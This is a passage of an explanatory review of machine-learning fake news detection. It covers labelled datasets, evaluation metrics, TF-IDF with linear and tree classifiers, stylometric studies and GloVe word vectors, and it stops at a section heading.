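# Detecting fake news from text with machine learning: from TF-IDF classifiers to CNN-LSTM and BERT-based models

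## The task, the datasets and how success is measured

Fake news detection from text is the task of predicting whether a news article, headline or short statement is fabricated, from its words alone. Interest rose sharply around the 2016 United States presidential election, and much of the data researchers still use comes from within a few years of it. The methods have changed more than the data. Early systems counted words, later ones used neural networks, and current ones start from language models already trained on very large collections of unlabelled text.

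Most of these systems use supervised classification. Researchers collect labelled texts, usually marked "fake" or "real", and split them into parts. They use one part, the training set, to train a program called a classifier, which adjusts its internal numbers to make its output match the labels as often as possible. They hold back another part, the test set. After training, the classifier predicts a label for each text in the test set, and the researchers count how often its predictions match the actual labels.

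Many classifiers produce a probability, so someone has to pick the threshold above which a text counts as fake. *Machine Learning Finds “Fake News” with 88% Accuracy* (McIntire, 2017) describes the dilemma this would pose for a company like Facebook. A strict filter would block most fake news but also some real news, while a lenient one would let through most real news but also some fake news.

Researchers agree less on what "fake" means than on the procedure. Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues (2018), in *FakeNewsNet*, define fake news as false information that people spread deliberately to deceive. But datasets rarely record anyone's intentions, and their compilers use different criteria. Khan, Khondaker and colleagues (2021), in *A Benchmark Study of Machine Learning Models for Online Fake News Detection*, built a corpus that labels articles from The Onion, a satirical site, as fake. In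 practice, fake news is whatever a dataset labels "fake", and a classifier's score measures agreement with that label.

### What the words can reveal

Fact-checking is a different task because it requires looking for evidence outside the claim. For example, Donald Trump once said that gross domestic product had just come in below zero and that this never happens. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, checked government economic figures, found that growth had been negative 42 times in 68 years, and gave the statement its worst rating, "pants on fire". The statement's vocabulary and grammar don't show that it is false, since a true sentence about negative growth would use almost the same words.

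The words in an article carry information about its style, topic and publisher. McIntire trained a simple classifier and listed the words most strongly associated with each class. The "fakest" included "Share" (a habit of web publishing) and "infowars" (the name of a conspiracy site), while politicians' names dominated the "realest". McIntire pointed out that mentioning a politician doesn't make an article more likely to be true. Such clues can still be useful, because a site that invents its stories may well write them in a recognisable style, which a classifier can detect without any information about the events. Shu and colleagues doubt that this is enough. People who write fake news intend to mislead, so a detector also needs other information, such as how users respond to a story on social media.

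The text of a claim is often not enough to settle whether it is true. In *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024) asked eight expert annotators to review 1,230 claims from 29 datasets. The annotators decided whether each claim gave enough context for a verdict, whether a web search could supply what was missing, or whether the claim was too vague even with a search. For example, "The senator said the earth is flat" is too vague to check unless we know which senator. All of the annotators, and an AI system given the same task, concluded that at least half of the claims are impossible to judge without a search. Paragraph-length texts did better because they contain more context. If a text-only classifier scores well on short, ambiguous claims, it is probably relying on some clue other than their truth.

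### Where the labels come from

A source-level label is based on the site that published the article. The compiler lists unreliable and trusted sites, downloads articles from both, and labels each article by its source without checking whether it is true. This takes little work, which is why the datasets with the most articles tend to use it. It also mislabels some articles, since unreliable sites sometimes publish true stories and good newspapers sometimes get things wrong. McIntire found an article from The Intercept, which McIntire considered a reputable news organisation, in the fake half of the data.

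A fact-checker assigns a claim-level label to a single statement or story after examining it. These labels are much more informative about truth, but they take expert time, and fact-checkers choose what to check. Shu and colleagues report that almost 90% of the stories on GossipCop, a site that rated celebrity news from 0 (fake) to 10 (real), scored below 5, mainly because the site existed to expose false stories. Researchers who rely on fact-checkers therefore have plenty of fake examples but have to find real ones elsewhere.

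The *FA-KES* dataset (Abu Salem, Al Feel and colleagues, 2019) allows a direct comparison between checking a story and trusting its publisher. It contains 804 English articles about the Syrian war from 15 outlets, including Reuters, the Syrian state agency SANA and Russia's Sputnik. Crowd workers read each article and extracted the date, the place, the number of civilians, women and children killed, the cause of death and the party blamed. The researchers matched these details to the records of the Violations Documentation Center, which documents deaths in the war, and used a clustering algorithm to separate articles that fit the records well from those that did not. They labelled 426 true and 378 fake.

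One of them, a media scholar, then judged 50 of the articles by the reputation of the source and how well the article attributed its information. These judgements agreed with the dataset's labels at a Cohen's kappa of 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The test was small, and the FA-KES labels depend on a single database and an automatic clustering, so the disagreement does not show which labels were wrong. But it suggests that source-level labels are a rough substitute for fact-checking, at least in war reporting, where an article can describe a real attack but get the death toll wrong.

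### The datasets that recur

Studies in this field often use the same few English datasets. The counts below come from the datasets' creators, except those for Fake or Real News, which come from Khan and colleagues, and those for ISOT and the Kaggle set, which come from *Fake News Detection Strategies under Dataset Bias* (Kishi, Arima and Iyatomi, 2026).

| Dataset | Size | Typical text | Basis of the label |
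|---|---|---|---|
| ISOT | 23,481 fake, 21,417 real | Full article | Publisher |
| Fake or Real News | 3,164 fake, 3,171 real | Article of about 765 words | Publisher |
| Kaggle Fake News | 12,726 fake, 13,267 real | Full article | Marked "unreliable" or "reliable" |
| LIAR | 12,836 statements in six grades | Statement of about 18 words | PolitiFact's verdict |
| FakeNewsNet, PolitiFact part | 432 fake, 624 real | Full article | PolitiFact's verdict |
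| FakeNewsNet, GossipCop part | 5,323 fake, 16,817 real | Full article | Fake: GossipCop's score. Real: publisher |
| FA-KES | 378 fake, 426 real | Full article | Match with casualty records |

The ISOT dataset began at the University of Victoria. *Detecting Opinion Spam and Fake News Using N-gram Analysis and Semantic Similarity* (Ahmed, 2017) combined 12,600 political articles from Reuters with 12,600 from sites that PolitiFact considered unreliable, all from 2016. The current version is larger and covers 2015 to 2018, but its real articles still all come from Reuters. Some open with the agency's name, which reveals the label, and *FakeSwarm* (2023) reports removing it before training. Kishi and colleagues class ISOT among the datasets with article-level labels, which seems generous because its articles count as real on the basis that Reuters published them.

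The fake half of McIntire's Fake or Real News comes from a collection on Kaggle, a site for sharing datasets and holding data-science competitions. According to the original description, reproduced in Baselight's *Getting Real About Fake News*, the articles come from 244 websites flagged by BS Detector, a browser extension that checked links against a hand-made list of unreliable domains. The collection's compiler left that list unchanged and warned users that they might disagree with some of it. For the real half, McIntire collected articles by outlets such as the New York Times, Bloomberg and the Guardian through AllSides, a site that gathers news from across the political spectrum. McIntire reports 10,558 articles in total, but Khan and colleagues count only 6,335 in the public repository, which is the version in the table.

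The Kaggle Fake News set is a separate collection, from a 2018 competition by a machine learning club. Each entry has a title, an author and a text, which may be incomplete. According to the field list in *fake news*, a code repository on GitHub, a label of 1 marks an article as "potentially unreliable" and 0 as reliable, so a label of 1 does not necessarily mean that the article is false. Kaggle no longer offers the set publicly.

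LIAR contains short statements, whereas the other datasets contain articles. For *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire*, Wang (2017) collected statements from PolitiFact, mostly from 2007 to 2016, that politicians and others had made in debates, interviews, advertisements and social media posts. PolitiFact's editors had graded each one pants on fire, false, barely true, half true, mostly true or true. The "pants on fire" grade has 1,050 statements, and each of the others has between 2,063 and 2,638. Wang also reviewed a sample of the editors' written justifications and mostly agreed with their verdicts (a kappa of 0.82). The dataset includes each speaker's party, job, home state and past record with PolitiFact, which a text-only classifier doesn't use.

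Many later experiments reduce the six grades to two. Khan and colleagues count the bottom three as fake and the top three as real, which makes 44% of the statements fake. This puts "barely true" and "half true", which are adjacent on PolitiFact's scale, in opposite classes. Scores on the two-way version are naturally higher than on the six-way one, so we need to know which version was used to interpret a LIAR score.

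FakeNewsNet uses two types of label. In the PolitiFact part, fact-checkers' verdicts decide both classes. In the GossipCop part, the fake stories are those that GossipCop scored below 5, while the real ones are everything that Shu and colleagues collected from E! Online, an entertainment site they considered trustworthy. Two papers that name FakeNewsNet may also not have used exactly the same data, because researchers often have to download the articles again and some pages have disappeared. *A Heuristic-driven Uncertainty based Ensemble Framework for Fake News Detection in Tweets* (2021) reports recovering 15,151 of GossipCop's 16,817 real items. Kishi and colleagues had 18,018 articles across both parts, compared with 23,196 in the original count.

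Researchers also combine datasets. *WELFake dataset for fake news detection in text data* describes a collection of 72,134 articles that merges the Kaggle, McIntire and Reuters sets with a smaller one from BuzzFeed. Because WELFake includes McIntire's data, good results on the two are not independent. The Combined Corpus of Khan and colleagues has 79,548 articles on a wider range of topics, including health, sport and the economy. Its real news comes from outlets as different as Reuters, Breitbart and the Washington Post.

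### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are correct. It is easy to understand, but it depends on how common each class is. In the GossipCop part of FakeNewsNet, 76% of the items are real, so a program that always answers "real" has an accuracy of 76% but detects none of the fake ones.

Precision and recall look at one class at a time. For the fake class, let TP be the number of fake articles that the classifier flags as fake, FP the number of real articles that it wrongly flags, and FN the number of fake articles that it misses. Then:

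- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged articles that really are fake
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of fake articles that the classifier flags
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of the two

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two numbers, so a classifier cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything (high recall, poor precision) or by flagging only one or two obvious cases (high precision, poor recall). Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 for the fake class and the F1 for the real class. The program that always answers "real" on GossipCop has an accuracy of 76%, but its macro F1 is a much fairer 0.43, the average of 0.86 on real items and 0 on fake ones.

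These numbers don't measure how well a detector would do on an ordinary stream of news, where fake articles are presumably much rarer than in a dataset that is half fake. If 100 of 10,000 articles (1%) are fake, a detector that is right on 95% of each class flags 95 of the fake articles and 495 of the 9,900 real ones. Only 95 of the 590 flagged articles are fake, a precision of about 16%. On a test set with equal numbers of fake and real articles, the same detector would have a precision of 95%, although its accuracy is 95% in both cases.

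Macro F1 does fall, from 0.95 on the balanced test set to 0.62 on the realistic stream, but its value also depends on the formula, which varies between papers. Khan and colleagues first average precision and recall over the two classes and then compute a single F1 from those averages, which gives 0.72 for the detector on the realistic stream. The two versions are usually close on balanced data, and most of the datasets above are roughly balanced. The difference is therefore rarely a serious problem when comparing published results, though it would be on data where fake news is rare.

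### Dividing the data

A score also depends on how researchers divide the texts into training and test sets. They usually do this at random, training on perhaps 80% of the collection and testing on the rest, as Khan and colleagues do with LIAR and Fake or Real News. Many also set aside a validation set for choosing settings, such as the number of passes over the training data, so that the test set doesn't influence those choices. Wang, for example, divides LIAR into 10,269 statements for training, 1,284 for validation and 1,283 for testing.

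Ahmed used five-fold cross-validation instead, which divides the data into five equal parts and trains the model five times, testing it on a different part each time. Averaging the five results makes the score depend less on any one split.

If a collection has no duplicates, a random split ensures that the test set contains only texts the classifier did not see in training, but those texts may come from the same publishers as the training texts. For example, if a site contributed 500 articles, an 80:20 split will put roughly 400 in the training set and 100 in the test set. This overlap is unavoidable for the real class in ISOT, because all of its articles come from one publisher.

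## Word counts with linear and tree classifiers, 2016 to 2018

The earliest fake news classifiers used word counts. Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues (2017), in *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News*, credit Victoria Rubin and colleagues with the first actual attempt, in 2016. Rubin's team converted 180 satirical and 180 real articles into weighted word counts and separated the two classes with F1 scores between 0.82 and 0.87. Satirists don't expect readers to believe them, so the result didn't show whether the method would work on stories written to deceive. Several groups tested this over the next two years, with results ranging from 92% accuracy to worse than always giving the same answer. Much of the difference seems to come from how they built their datasets.

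### Turning an article into weights

A classifier needs numbers, and the simplest way to get them is to count how often each word in a fixed vocabulary occurs in the article. Researchers call the result a bag of words, because it records which words the article contains but not their order. Raw counts give the most influence to words like "the", which appear almost everywhere and carry little information about any particular article. TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) corrects for this by reducing the weight of words that many documents share. Ahmed defines it as follows:

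- TF = occurrences of the word in the document / total words in the document
- IDF = 1 + log(number of documents / number of documents that contain the word)
- TF-IDF = TF × IDF

Suppose the word "people" occurs 5 times in a 200-word document, and 100 of the 500 documents in the collection contain it. TF is 5/200 = 0.025. IDF is 1 + log(500/100), which is 1.699 with a base-10 logarithm, so the weight is 0.025 × 1.699 = 0.0425. Ahmed's thesis uses this example without stating the base, but its IDF of 1.69 implies base 10. It gives the product as 0.04056, which is a small arithmetic error.

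The base of the logarithm affects how much extra weight the formula gives rare words. A word that occurs in all 500 documents has an IDF of 1 in any base, while a word that occurs in only one has an IDF of 3.70 in base 10 and 7.21 with natural logarithms.

Ahmed computed the weights with scikit-learn, a Python library that many later researchers also use. By default, scikit-learn uses the raw count as TF and smooths the IDF to 1 + ln((1 + N) / (1 + n)), where N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain the word. Adding 1 to both N and n has the same effect as adding a document that contains every word once, and it avoids division by zero. For "people", the smoothed IDF is 2.60 and the weight is 5 × 2.60 = 13.0.

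The library then divides every weight in the document by the square root of the sum of their squares. This gives the vector of weights a length of 1, so a long article doesn't get larger weights than a short one just because it has more words. For example, pasting an article twice into the same file would not change its representation.

Most researchers also clean the text first. Ahmed converted it to lower case, deleted punctuation and other non-letters, removed stop words (common words such as "the", "of" and "is") and applied a stemmer, which cuts words to a common stem so that "running" and "run" count as the same word. Cleaning makes the vocabulary smaller, but it also removes capital letters and exclamation marks, which are useful clues.

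TF-IDF does not always improve much on raw counts. In *Implementation of Machine Learning and Deep Learning Techniques for Fake News Detection*, Mishra, Attri and colleagues (2026) report average scores of 0.903 with TF-IDF and 0.900 with raw counts across four datasets.

### How the classifiers use the weights

Naive Bayes starts with how common each class is and then updates the odds for every word in the article. If "breaking" makes up 4 in 10,000 words of fake articles and 1 in 10,000 words of real ones, each occurrence multiplies the odds that the article is fake by four. TF-IDF weights can replace word counts in the same formula. The method is "naive" because it assumes that words occur independently within each class. "Hillary" and "Clinton" nearly always appear together in election news, so Naive Bayes counts much the same evidence twice, which tends to make its probabilities too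 extreme.

Logistic regression gives each word a coefficient, multiplies it by the word's weight in the article, and adds up the products. If z is the sum plus a constant, the estimated probability that the article is fake is 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Training chooses the coefficients that make the training labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large coefficients so that the model doesn't rely too heavily on words from a handful of articles. Training also adjusts the coefficients of related words to each other, so logistic regression double-counts their evidence less than Naive Bayes does.

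The made-up headline "Breaking: video of senator in Washington" has four words left after we remove the stop words. If they are equally rare, each has a weight of 0.5 after normalisation. The coefficients below are invented, but the signs for three of the words follow *Truth of Varying Shades*, in which Rashkin, Choi and colleagues found "breaking" and "video" among their classifier's strongest indicators of a hoax and "washington" among its strongest indicators of trusted news.

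| Word | Weight | Coefficient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| breaking | 0.5 | +3.0 | +1.5 |
| video | 0.5 | +2.2 | +1.1 |
| senator | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| washington | 0.5 | −1.8 | −0.9 |

With a constant of zero, z is 1.3 and the probability of "fake" is 79%. If an editor deletes "Breaking", the other three weights rise to 0.577, z falls to −0.23, and the probability drops to 44%. The headline is then no longer classified as fake, although its claim is the same.

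Bags of words also leave out word order, so no classifier that works from them can tell "Senator sues newspaper" from "Newspaper sues senator". Pérez-Rosas, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic Detection of Fake News*, found a worse case while collecting celebrity stories. The fake headline was "Aniston gets into fight with husband" and the legitimate one was "Aniston did NOT get into fight with husband". Many lists of stop words include "did" and "not", so after cleaning and stemming both headlines become "aniston get fight husband". In such cases the researchers looked for legitimate articles with more distinct wording, and they paired this fake story with one about the couple enjoying dinner. This made the data more varied but also removed some of the pairs that are hardest for a word-count model to tell apart.

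N-grams preserve some word order. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, so a unigram is a single word and a bigram is a pair. With bigrams, the two lawsuit headlines differ because one contains "senator sues" and the other "newspaper sues". TF-IDF works the same way for n-grams as for words, with each distinct n-gram as a vocabulary entry.

A linear support vector machine (SVM) also adds up coefficients times weights, but training sets the coefficients to give the boundary with the widest gap between the fake and real training articles, with a penalty for articles that are too close to it or on the wrong side. Articles far from the boundary on the correct side don't affect its position. The sign of the score gives the class, and the basic method doesn't produce a probability.

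A decision tree applies a series of yes/no tests, such as whether the weight of "breaking" is above 0.1, and predicts from the answers. It can use combinations of words that a weighted sum can't express, for example by treating "breaking" as a sign of fake news only in articles that don't contain "spokesman". A single tree easily fits chance patterns in the training data, so researchers usually combine many. A random forest trains each tree on a random sample of the articles, considers only a random selection of words at each test, and combines the trees' predictions by vote. Gradient boosting builds small trees one after another, fits each to the remaining errors, and adds up their outputs. Neither method recovers word order, because the input is the same word weights that the linear models use.

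### Ahmed's comparison of six classifiers

Ahmed first tried this approach on political articles from several years and reached 98% accuracy. If fake and real articles come from different periods, a classifier can separate them by the names and events they mention. Ahmed therefore made the task harder by using only articles related to the US election, 1,000 fake and 1,000 real, from the 2016 collection that later grew into ISOT. The best accuracy was 92%. The two experiments may have differed in other ways, but the drop suggests that some of the original accuracy came from topics and dates.

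The comparison covered six classifiers:

- a linear SVM
- logistic regression
- a linear model trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the coefficients after each example or small group of examples
- an SVM that allows a curved boundary
- a decision tree
- k-nearest neighbours, which gives an article the most common label among the training articles most similar to it

Ahmed tested each classifier with unigrams, bigrams, trigrams and four-grams separately, keeping the top 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 or 50,000 and using either term frequency alone or TF-IDF. This gave 192 combinations, each evaluated with five-fold cross-validation. The table shows the best accuracy (%) for each classifier and n-gram length with TF-IDF.

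| Classifier | Unigrams | Bigrams | Trigrams | Four-grams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 92 | 89 | 87 | 81 |
| Logistic regression | 89 | 88 | 88 | 81 |
| SGD | 89 | 87 | 86 | 80 |
| Decision tree | 89 | 85 | 87 | 74 |
| SVM, curved boundary | 86 | 78 | 71 | 55 |
| K-nearest neighbours | 83 | 68 | 73 | 69 |

Ahmed concludes that linear classifiers did better than non-linear ones. This is true of the SVMs, but the decision tree tied with logistic regression and SGD on unigrams. For an accuracy near 90% on 2,000 articles, sampling error alone is about 1.3 percentage points either way, and picking the highest of 192 results favours one that was high partly by chance. The linear model that scored 92% is probably a little better than the other linear models, which scored 89%.

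A fairly short list of words was enough for most of the linear SVM's accuracy. It scored 89% with only 1,000 unigrams, and stayed there until it rose to 92% with 50,000. TF-IDF raised its accuracy by two to five percentage points over term frequency alone, but the best logistic regression scored 89% with either weighting.

The nonlinear SVM was only 37% accurate when it used 5,000 or 10,000 four-grams (four-word phrases). Uninformative phrases would still give an accuracy of about 50%, the same as guessing, so this result points to a problem with the model's settings or the set-up of the test.

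### Why longer phrases did worse

All six classifiers did worse with four-grams than with unigrams, mainly because long phrases rarely repeat. Hundreds of election articles contain the word "email", but a sequence of four stemmed words such as "fbi reopen email investig" might occur in only two or three. A classifier can't estimate a reliable coefficient from so few examples. A new article may also contain few or none of the phrases the classifier learned. If it contains none, every phrase's weight in that article is zero and the prediction depends only on the model's constant.

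The effect of vocabulary size fits this explanation. For the linear SVM with TF-IDF, going from 1,000 to 50,000 features raised accuracy from 71% to 81% with four-grams, but only from 89% to 92% with unigrams. A longer list of phrases is more likely to include some that appear in a new article.

The phrases that do repeat may also identify the publisher rather than show whether a story is true. An invitation to follow a website on Facebook, printed under every article, is a four-gram that repeats reliably but identifies only the site. Potthast and colleagues discarded n-grams that occurred in less than 10% of their documents, partly because most of the rare ones were unique to a single publisher.

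Each of Ahmed's tests replaced single words with longer n-grams instead of adding the longer n-grams to them, so the results don't show that phrases are useless. Other researchers in this period combined n-gram lengths, typically unigrams with bigrams. The best length also depends on the text. On 1,600 hotel reviews, half of them fake, Ahmed's linear SVM reached 90% with bigrams and 87% with unigrams, though four-grams again did worst, at 77%.

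### Counting style instead of words

Other studies replaced word counts with a few measurements of each article's writing style. Researchers hoped that style would carry over to new topics better than words do, because an author's habits change more slowly than the names in the news.

Horne and Adalı (2017), in *This Just In*, used two small collections of fake and real political news. One had 36 real and 35 fake articles from a BuzzFeed list of stories that were popular on Facebook before the election. For the other, they collected 75 real, 75 fake and 75 satirical articles from sites they had already classified. They measured dozens of features, used statistical tests to find the ones that differed most between classes, and trained a linear SVM on the top four.

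The SVM separated fake from real articles in the larger collection with 71% accuracy using four features of the body text: the number of nouns, the number of words, the number of quotes and the share of distinct words. Accuracy was higher for headlines, at 78%, using the share of stop words, the number of nouns, the average word length and a readability score. Fake headlines were longer and had more proper nouns and more words in capitals, but fewer stop words. One began "BREAKING BOMBSHELL: NYPD Blows Whistle on New Hillary Emails" and went on to list several alleged crimes. A typical real one was "Preexisting Conditions and Republican Plans to Replace Obamacare". In the BuzzFeed collection, accuracy was higher for bodies (77%) than for headlines (71%). With conflicting results and so few articles, it is hard to say which part is more informative.

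Satire was much easier to separate from real news (91% on the body text) than from fake news (67%). Horne and Adalı took this as evidence that fake news persuades in a similar way to satire, through quick associations rather than arguments. They also described fake articles as more repetitive, but their results show a higher share of distinct words in fake articles than in real ones, which by their definition means less repetition. Fake articles were shorter, and short texts naturally repeat fewer words.

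Ahmed later ran n-grams and a linear SVM on Horne and Adalı's data and reached 87%, against their 71%. This isn't a fair comparison of word counts and style, because Horne and Adalı used only four numbers per article, which can hold far less information than the thousands in Ahmed's model. The larger collection also has source-level labels, so the n-gram model could have scored higher only because it is better at recognising sites.

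### When the topics match

Pérez-Rosas and colleagues controlled the subject matter more carefully. They collected and manually checked 240 excerpts from mainstream news in six areas (sport, business, entertainment, politics, technology and education). They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to write a fake version of each. The workers had to keep the names, imitate a journalist's style and avoid unrealistic content. One real excerpt reports that the Nintendo Switch console will launch in March for $299, and its fake version announces a promotional price of $99. The second dataset has 100 fake and 100 legitimate celebrity stories from the web, verified using gossip-checking sites.

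They trained linear SVMs on several kinds of features, with five-fold cross-validation. LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) is a program that counts words in categories such as emotion, certainty and pronouns. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Features | Crowdsourced fakes | Celebrity stories |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | 78 | 50 |
| Punctuation | 71 | 70 |
| LIWC categories and punctuation | 70 | 67 |
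| Grammar rules | 65 | 67 |
| Unigrams and bigrams, TF-IDF | 62 | 67 |
| All features | 74 | 73 |

On the crowdsourced set, TF-IDF scored 62%, compared with 92% in Ahmed's experiment. Part of the gap must be due to size, since this dataset has only 480 excerpts of about 135 words each. But pairing real and fake versions of each story also removes most of what a word-count model normally relies on. Both versions of the Nintendo story mention Nintendo, the console and March, so those words don't help tell them apart. If the real version is in the training set and the fake one is in the test set, the words they share even count as evidence that the fake one is real.

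Eleven punctuation counts did better than hundreds of n-grams on both datasets. The usual cleaning procedure deletes punctuation before training, which removes these useful features.

The 78% for readability may reflect a difference between professional and amateur writing rather than between real and fake news. In the crowdsourced set, news organisations published all of the real excerpts, and paid members of the public wrote all of the fakes. On the celebrity stories, where both classes came from published sources, readability did no better than chance. Pérez-Rosas and colleagues note that the crowdsourced writers imitated news style successfully, but their fakes could still differ measurably from the real excerpts in word and sentence length.

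The classifiers also transferred badly between the two datasets. A model with all the features was 56% accurate when trained on celebrity stories and tested on crowdsourced ones, and 51% accurate in the opposite direction, where it labeled nearly everything legitimate. Transfer between topics within the crowdsourced set was much better. When the researchers trained on five of the six news areas and tested on the sixth, accuracy with all the features was between 75% and 85%. So the model still worked on a new topic as long as the same kind of writer had produced the fakes.

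Two volunteers who judged the same texts did about as well as the classifiers. They labeled 71% and 70% of the crowdsourced items correctly, and 80% and 77% of the celebrity stories.

### New publishers

Rashkin and colleagues used far more text, comparing trusted news agency articles with satire, hoaxes and propaganda from seven unreliable sites. They used word lists that earlier researchers had compiled for other purposes. Swear words appeared 7 times as often in the unreliable articles as in the trusted ones, and "you" appeared 6.7 times as often. The unreliable articles also had more superlatives and more adverbs such as "inevitably". Trusted articles had more numbers, references to money and words about hearing, possibly because reporters were quoting what people had told them.

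The researchers then trained a form of logistic regression on TF-IDF weights for unigrams, bigrams and trigrams to sort articles into the four types. Its F1 score was 0.91 on held-out articles from the same sites as the training data and 0.65 on articles from other sites. Guessing would score 0.26, so much of what the model learned applied to new publishers, but a random split would have hidden the drop in F1 score.

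Some of the heavily weighted terms help to explain the drop. The terms included "washington" and "on monday" for trusted news, "liberals" and "trump" for hoaxes, and "vaccines" and "syria" for propaganda. An unreliable site that writes about other subjects would use those words less often, and a reliable newspaper also has to cover Syria.

Short political statements, which have few words to count and no headline or house style, were even harder to classify. Rashkin and colleagues collected quotes with PolitiFact ratings and kept all of a speaker's quotes in the same part of the data, so that a model couldn't succeed by recognising the speaker. With two classes, logistic regression on TF-IDF weights and LIWC categories had a macro F1 of 0.55, compared with 0.39 for always predicting the more common class. With all six PolitiFact grades, it scored 0.22.

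### Partisan writing and false writing

None of these studies compares true and false articles from the same unreliable publishers. The final version of *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News* (Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues, 2018) does, because journalists had checked every article in its corpus individually. The corpus contains 1,627 articles over seven weekdays in September 2016 from three mainstream publishers, three hyperpartisan (extremely one-sided) publishers on the left and three on the right. Four BuzzFeed journalists rated each article as mostly true, a mixture of true and false, mostly false, or without factual content. The researchers counted "mixture" and "mostly false" as fake, which gave 299 fake articles, 97% of them from hyperpartisan publishers.

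Their style features included short runs of characters, stop words, parts of speech, ten readability scores, and the number of links and quotations. They trained random forests and compared them with a bag-of-words model. They also split the data by publisher, so no test article came from a publisher in the training set.

The first task was to separate hyperpartisan from mainstream articles. The style model had an F1 of 0.78 for the hyperpartisan class and the bag of words had 0.74, compared with 0.66 for labeling every article hyperpartisan. The second task was to separate fake from true articles, using only the hyperpartisan ones. A single model for both political sides had an F1 for the fake class of 0.41 with style and 0.44 with the bag of words. Separate models for the left and the right both reached 0.46. All of these scores were below the 0.56 from labeling every article fake. The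 best accuracy was 58%, also below the 61% from labeling every article real.

Potthast and colleagues also found that the two political extremes write in a similar style. A style model trained only on right-wing and mainstream articles classified 74% of left-wing articles as right-wing, and one trained only on left-wing and mainstream articles classified 66% of right-wing articles as left-wing. The figures for the bag-of-words model were 68% and 48%, which suggests that word counts depend more on the subjects each side writes about.

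They checked this with unmasking, which repeatedly trains a classifier to separate two groups of texts and removes the features that separate them best. If accuracy falls quickly, only a few superficial features distinguished the groups. Accuracy fell fastest when separating left-wing from right-wing texts, which agrees with the other results.

The failure to detect falsehood has some limits as evidence, because only 291 of the hyperpartisan articles were fake, and 204 of those mixed false and accurate information. Entirely false articles might have a more recognisable style. But the authors counted mixtures as fake because fake news is rarely false throughout, and a detector for political news would have to deal with the same mixtures.

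A word-count model's high score on a dataset with source-level labels may have little to do with falsehood. If a compiler had labelled this corpus by publisher, with every hyperpartisan article as fake, 749 articles with factual content would have that label, but the journalists rated 458 of them (61%) mostly true. A classifier could agree perfectly with the publisher labels and still be wrong about most of the articles it flagged. Ahmed's election data have the same structure, since the fake articles come from unreliable sites and the real ones from Reuters. The 92% therefore shows that word counts can separate those two groups of sources, but not whether they could pick out the false articles within either group.

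Potthast and colleagues raise a similar objection to Horne and Adalı, whose test articles could come from the same sites as their training articles. They suggest instead using style as a first filter to find hyperpartisan articles, which fact-checkers would then check for false stories. In their corpus, a perfect filter would cut the number of articles to check by about half and miss only 8 of the 299 fake ones. Their actual classifier found 89% of the hyperpartisan articles, and 69% of the articles it flagged were hyperpartisan.

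## Convolutional and recurrent networks over GloVe vectors, 2017 to 2021

A TF-IDF classifier treats words as unrelated, so what it learns about "senator" doesn't carry over to "congressman". It also loses word order, apart from the short runs that n-grams preserve. From about 2017, researchers tried to fix the first problem with word vectors, which give related words similar numbers, and the second with convolutional and recurrent networks, which process words in sequence. Their reported accuracies range from 23% on LIAR to 99% on ISOT. Khalid, Ramzan and colleagues were still proposing a version of this approach in 2025, in *Harnessing interpretable novel combination of GloVe embedding with deep CNN-BiLSTM neural network*.

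### What a GloVe vector contains

A word vector is a list of numbers, usually between 50 and 300 of them, that stands for one word. GloVe (Global Vectors), which Jeffrey Pennington, Richard Socher and Christopher Manning of Stanford University published in 2014, learns these lists from a large collection of unlabelled text. It starts by counting. Let X_ij be the number of times word j occurs near word i, with closer neighbours counting for more. GloVe then looks for vectors that satisfy, as nearly as possible:

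w_i · w̃_j + b_i + b̃_j ≈ log X_ij

The dot product w_i · w̃_j multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds the results. Each word has one vector as a centre word (w) and another as a neighbour (w̃), and users normally use their sum. The constants b_i and b̃_j account for how common each word is overall. Saeed and Al Solami (2023), in *Fake News Detection Using Machine Learning and Deep Learning Methods*, describe the dot product as the logarithm of the probability of one word given the other. This is equivalent, because that probability is X_ij divided by a total for word i, and b_i can account for the total.

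No set of vectors fits every pair exactly, so training minimises a weighted sum of squared errors:

J = Σ f(X_ij) (w_i · w̃_j + b_i + b̃_j − log X_ij)²

The weight f is (X_ij / 100)^0.75 for counts below 100 and 1 for higher counts. This gives rare pairs, whose counts are mostly noise, less influence than common ones. Pairs that never occur together have a weight of zero, which avoids taking the logarithm of zero.

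Suppose "senator" occurs near "voted" 1,000 times and near "recipe" 10 times. The natural logarithms of these counts are 6.9 and 2.3, so (leaving the constants aside) the dot product of the vectors for "senator" and "voted" should be 4.6 higher than that for "senator" and "recipe". The "recipe" pair has a weight of only 0.18 in training. "Congressman" occurs near much the same words in similar proportions, so its dot products with them should be similar, and its vector ends up close to the one for "senator".

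The most widely used GloVe vectors were trained on 6 billion words of Wikipedia and newswire text and cover 400,000 words. A fake news classifier looks up the vector for each word in an article. If "congressman" never appears in the training articles, the classifier can still treat it much like "senator", which has a similar vector, whereas a TF-IDF model would have no coefficient for it. This advantage matters most when labelled data is scarce.

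Some text cleaning that suits TF-IDF can harm models that use GloVe vectors. For example, a stemmer turns "investigation" into "investig", which is unlikely to have a useful GloVe vector.

GloVe gives each spelling one vector, whatever the sentence. "Bank" has the same vector in a story about a loan and one about a flooded river, and since the standard vectors ignore capitals, "trump" the verb shares a vector with Trump the president. Saeed and Al Solami point out that BERT, unlike the earlier methods, gives a word different vectors depending on how a text uses it. GloVe can also give similar vectors to words with opposite meanings, which seems a worse problem for news. "Confirmed" and "denied" tend to have similar vectors because they occur near the same kinds of words (officials, reports, allegations). A network that uses these vectors has to learn the difference from the labelled articles.

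### Why not just average the vectors?

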